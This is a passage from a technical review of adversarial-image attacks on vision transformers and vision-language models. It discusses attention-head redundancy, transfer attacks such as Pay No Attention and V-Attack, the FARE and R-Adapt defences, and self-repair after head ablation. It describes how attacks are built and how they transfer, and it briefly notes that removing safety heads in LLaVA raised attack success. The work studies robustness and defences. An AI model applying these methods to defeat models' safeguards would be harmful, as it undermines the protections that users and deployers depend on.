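The results for shuffling alone all concern image classifiers. Liu and colleagues tested four vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL-2.5 and DeepSeek-VL), but only with the full attack. They generated the adversarial images on ViT-B/16 and asked each model to choose a label from a list of 1,000. The full attack beat the best earlier method by an average of 2.2 points. The gain was 5.5 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 2.6 on InternVL-2.5, but averaged well under a point on the other two. These results are weak evidence that redundancy among heads explains attacks on vision-language models.

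### How similar the heads are

Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that one reason heads might respond alike to an attack is that layer normalisation reduces the differences between heads and layers by rescaling the tokens before each attention block. This could explain why Attention-Fool worked as well when it averaged its objective over all heads as when it favoured those easiest to influence.

The similarity also depends on training. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compares last-layer attention maps from two versions of DeiT-S, a small image classifier. In the ordinary version, the maps of the six heads were mostly sparse and resembled each other. After adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, different heads responded to different parts and objects. The heads were therefore more distinct in the more robust model,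 which is the opposite of what one would expect if each distinct head gave attackers another way in. But the comparison was made by eye from example maps, and adversarial training changes much more than the heads.

### Ignoring attention gradients

An older result also suggests that transfer attacks don't need precise control over where heads attend. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called Pay No Attention. The model still computes its attention weights as usual, but the attacker treats them as constants when computing the gradient, which drops the routing term and keeps only the content term.

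They made 2,000 images on ViT-B/16 and tried them on other image classifiers. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Victims of the attack by Wei and colleagues | Full gradient | Attention weights treated as constants |
|---|---|---|
| Other vision transformers | 26.97 | 42.47 |
| Ordinary convolutional networks | 10.63 | 18.75 |
| Convolutional networks trained to resist attacks | 5.50 | 10.97 |

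Elsewhere the paper gives the first baseline as 29.92%, which would make the gain about 13 points instead of 15. Wei and colleagues also divided the 12 layers into three groups and tried every combination. The images transferred worse as more groups used gradients through attention weights.

Wei and colleagues explain that the routing term exploits properties of attention that are specific to one model. That would also fit the poor transfer of Attention Hijacking to other models, since the attack relied heavily on changing attention in one vision-language model. The routing term may help an attacker who has the victim model's weights, but an attacker who has only a substitute model may do better without it.

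The experiment doesn't show that heads are unimportant. The gradient still passes through the values of every head, and a few heads could account for most of the effect. The finished images may also change where heads attend, even though the attacker didn't optimise for this.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) use "multiple discriminative pathways" to mean the layers of an image classifier, so their paper, *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, is not evidence of separate routes through heads. They took the class token after each layer and gave it to the final classifier, as if the network ended there. This turns a 12-layer model into 12 classifiers, and attacking them all at once produced images that transferred better. The classifiers overlap heavily, since the one that ends at layer 9 includes layers 1 to 8. Without further training, the first six had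 accuracy close to zero.

### Where robustness sits in FARE

Another approach is to start from a model that resists attacks and find out which components make it resistant. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who also developed V-Attack, did this in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* with FARE, a version of CLIP that its developers trained further on images attacked at a budget of 4/255.

Researchers replaced the components of ordinary CLIP, one after another from the input onward, with those of FARE, a version of CLIP trained on attacked images. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, attacks at 4/255 reduced ordinary CLIP's accuracy to zero. Replacing only the patch embedding, the linear map that turns patches into tokens, raised accuracy under attack to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention block in the first layer raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little. The pattern was similar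 on four more datasets, and when the replacement components came from TeCoA, another version of CLIP trained on attacked images.

Most of the gain therefore comes from FARE's patch embedding, which acts before any attention head. It preserves coarse shapes and suppresses fine detail, which removes some of the attacker's noise. The first attention block then produces nearly the same output for every picture. The average cosine similarity between its outputs for two random photographs was 0.985 in FARE and 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

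Nie and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit for robustness among the heads of this first block. Most of the credit went to heads that attend strongly to plain white regions. A few heads had negative values, meaning they slightly reduced robustness. Their attention was more spread out and followed the objects more closely.

A head that always attends to blank regions gives later layers a nearly constant vector, which an attacker can hardly change. Most heads in the block seem to help in the same way, so FARE's robustness doesn't depend on any single head. The negative heads are the most likely weak points, but Nie and colleagues describe their effect as marginal and do not report whether neutralising them would protect the model more than neutralising other heads.

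The Shapley analysis can support a causal claim about which heads improve robustness, but the link between a head's contribution and its attention to blank white regions is still a correlation across heads. The paper nevertheless calls the analysis causal evidence that attending to these regions is a main source of robustness. A researcher could test this claim by moving a helpful head's attention from the background to the object and checking whether robustness falls.

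The head-by-head analysis also covers only Caltech256. Nie and colleagues observe that FARE's focus on white areas is particularly clear in pictures with blank backgrounds, so these heads might be less useful for other pictures. Their defence, R-Adapt, provides an indirect check. It makes ordinary CLIP imitate FARE by slightly blurring the image with a filter and replacing some or all of the first attention block's output with a fixed set of vectors. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack at 4/255.

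| Dataset | No defence | Fixed vectors only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 0.0 | 44.2 | 57.5 | 82.5 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 0.0 | 16.3 | 30.3 | 71.3 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.0 | 17.6 | 27.9 | 58.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.0 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 36.7 |

The fixed vectors alone helped about 25 times as much on Caltech256 as on EuroSAT. CLIP is less accurate on EuroSAT's satellite images without an attack (54.8%, compared with 88.1% on Caltech256), but that explains only a small part of the gap. The Shapley values from Caltech256 may therefore not hold for other kinds of images. The finding that the earliest components matter most has better support, because Nie and colleagues repeated the replacement experiment on several datasets.

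R-Adapt also provides strong evidence of redundancy. The version that takes its fixed vectors from FARE uses them to replace the first attention block's entire output, so none of the heads in that block can respond to the picture. Average accuracy on clean images over 16 datasets fell only from 69.8% to 64.5%, and the filter may account for part of the loss. Accuracy under attack rose from zero to 55.6% in the main test and 53.8% against ordinary projected gradient descent. Ordinary CLIP evidently keeps most of its accuracy without these heads. But showing that they are especially vulnerable would require making the same replacement in another layer and finding that it protects the model less.

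Nie and colleagues also tested the defence on complete vision-language models, using V-Attack at 16/255. V-Attack targets value vectors in the last attention block of CLIP, but a defence at the start of the encoder stopped most of the attacks. The share of captions that correctly named the original object rose from 21.3% to 85.3% for LLaVA with the strongest setting, and from 28.7% to 76.7% for Qwen3-VL. This suggests that attacks on late heads depend on disturbances that an early repair can remove, so those heads are not fully separate routes of attack. Nie and colleagues do not state whether they optimised V-Attack against the defended encoder, and an attacker who did so might get around the defence.

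### When other components make up for a removed head

Redundancy also makes ablation harder to interpret. If a researcher removes a head, later components may change their output and restore part of what it contributed, which is called compensation or self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this in language models, where removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches components off during training.

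One can measure compensation by comparing two numbers:

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head adds 2.0 directly to the score of the correct answer. Removing it changes its direct contribution by −2.0, but the score falls by only 0.5. The self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. A researcher who looked only at the final score would conclude that the head added 0.5, a quarter of its direct contribution.

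*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much later components compensate when a head is removed from Pythia-1B, a text-only model. It tested each head on a million tokens of text and used only the 2% where the head's direct effect was largest, to exclude tokens where the head had little effect. Later components partly compensated for many heads in the later layers, but removing these heads still had a small, noticeable effect on the output.

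Later heads can compensate for a removed head without taking over its job. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a language model in which three heads copy the correct name to the output and two later heads normally lower that name's score. Removing the three copying heads made the two later heads suppress the name less, which accounted for 39% of the compensation, or self-repair. Other later heads acted as backups and increased the name's score.

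An attack can seem independent of a head it uses, because later heads may compensate when that head is removed. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of images, and eight heads carry most of its effect. If a researcher removes those heads and later heads compensate, the success rate might fall only to 70% on the same attacked images. The attack would then seem to depend only weakly on the eight heads. Compensation can also work against an attacker, by restoring the correct answer after an attack has disabled a head.

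A researcher can avoid being misled by measuring a head's direct contribution as well as the effect of removing it. Removing suspected backup heads along with it and using Shapley values also help.

All three papers concern text-only models, and no one seems to have made a comparable measurement of compensation in vision-language models. The closest evidence is the jump in attack success when Zheng and colleagues removed 64 safety heads from LLaVA instead of 32. The second 32 heads might have been compensating for the first 32, but they might equally have mattered independently.

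Kim and colleagues' regressions provide some evidence that compensation is limited, at least when a model names the main object in a photograph. If heads compensated strongly for one another, each head's effect would depend on which others were switched on, and a simple sum of head contributions would have fitted less well. The result doesn't rule out compensation by feed-forward networks, which stayed on throughout.

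### Whether more heads mean more ways in

A model with more heads might seem to have more places where something can go wrong. Whether that makes it easier to attack depends on how heads fail and how the model combines them. Suppose, as an invented case, that a certain perturbation makes each head in a layer fail with probability 0.1. If 12 heads fail independently and one failure is enough to change the answer, the probability of a wrong answer is

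1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72

If the heads all respond to the same information, they might fail together or not at all, and the probability that the answer changes is then 0.1. If they fail independently but the answer changes only when more than half of them fail, the probability is about 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The table shows what happens if the number of heads doubles.

| When the answer changes | 12 heads | 24 heads |
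|---|---|---|
| Heads fail independently, and one failure is enough | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| All heads fail together | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heads fail independently, and more than half must fail | 0.00005 | 0.00000009 |

Doubling the number of heads can thus make the attack easier, make no difference, or make it nearly impossible, depending on which of the three assumptions holds, so the number of heads alone is a poor predictor of how vulnerable a model is.

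Real attacks don't fit any of these cases well, because an attacker doesn't wait for heads to fail at random. The same pixels affect every head, and projected gradient descent looks for a pattern whose effects add up. If the correct answer leads by 1.0 and the attacker lowers the contribution of each of 12 heads by 0.1, the lead becomes

1.0 − 12 × 0.1 = −0.2

and the answer changes, although no single head has failed. An attack of this kind needs many heads but no particular one.

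A model can have more heads without changing size if each head is smaller. In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) trained separate versions of DeiT-Ti, a very small image classifier, with between 1 and 12 heads per layer and the same total width. They attacked each version with a single gradient step. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Heads per layer | Clean images | Attacked images |
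|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0 | 17.6 |
| 2 | 71.7 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 73.1 | 22.8 |
| 6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |
| 8 | 73.9 | 25.2 |
| 12 | 73.5 | 24.7 |

Accuracy under attack rose with the number of heads up to eight and then fell slightly. Better clean accuracy doesn't explain all of the rise, because the version with one head kept about 26% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the version with eight kept 34%. Mao and colleagues suggest that a suitable number of heads supplies varied information without too much redundancy.

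A single gradient step is a weak attack, so these figures don't show how the models would perform against projected gradient descent. The differences between 6, 8 and 12 heads are also small enough that retraining the models might change them. Other design changes had larger effects. The standard model scored 22.3% under attack. The score rose to 28.4% when Mao and colleagues replaced the class token with an average over the patch tokens, and to 31.9% when they added convolutions to the feed-forward networks.

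*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) also found that adding heads improved robustness, as measured by the paper's own score, in Swin, another family of image classifiers. It notes that fewer dimensions per head can lower clean accuracy. Neither experiment supports the idea that each extra head gives an attacker another weakness to exploit. There seems to be no published experiment that varies the number of heads in a vision-language model while keeping the model's size fixed.
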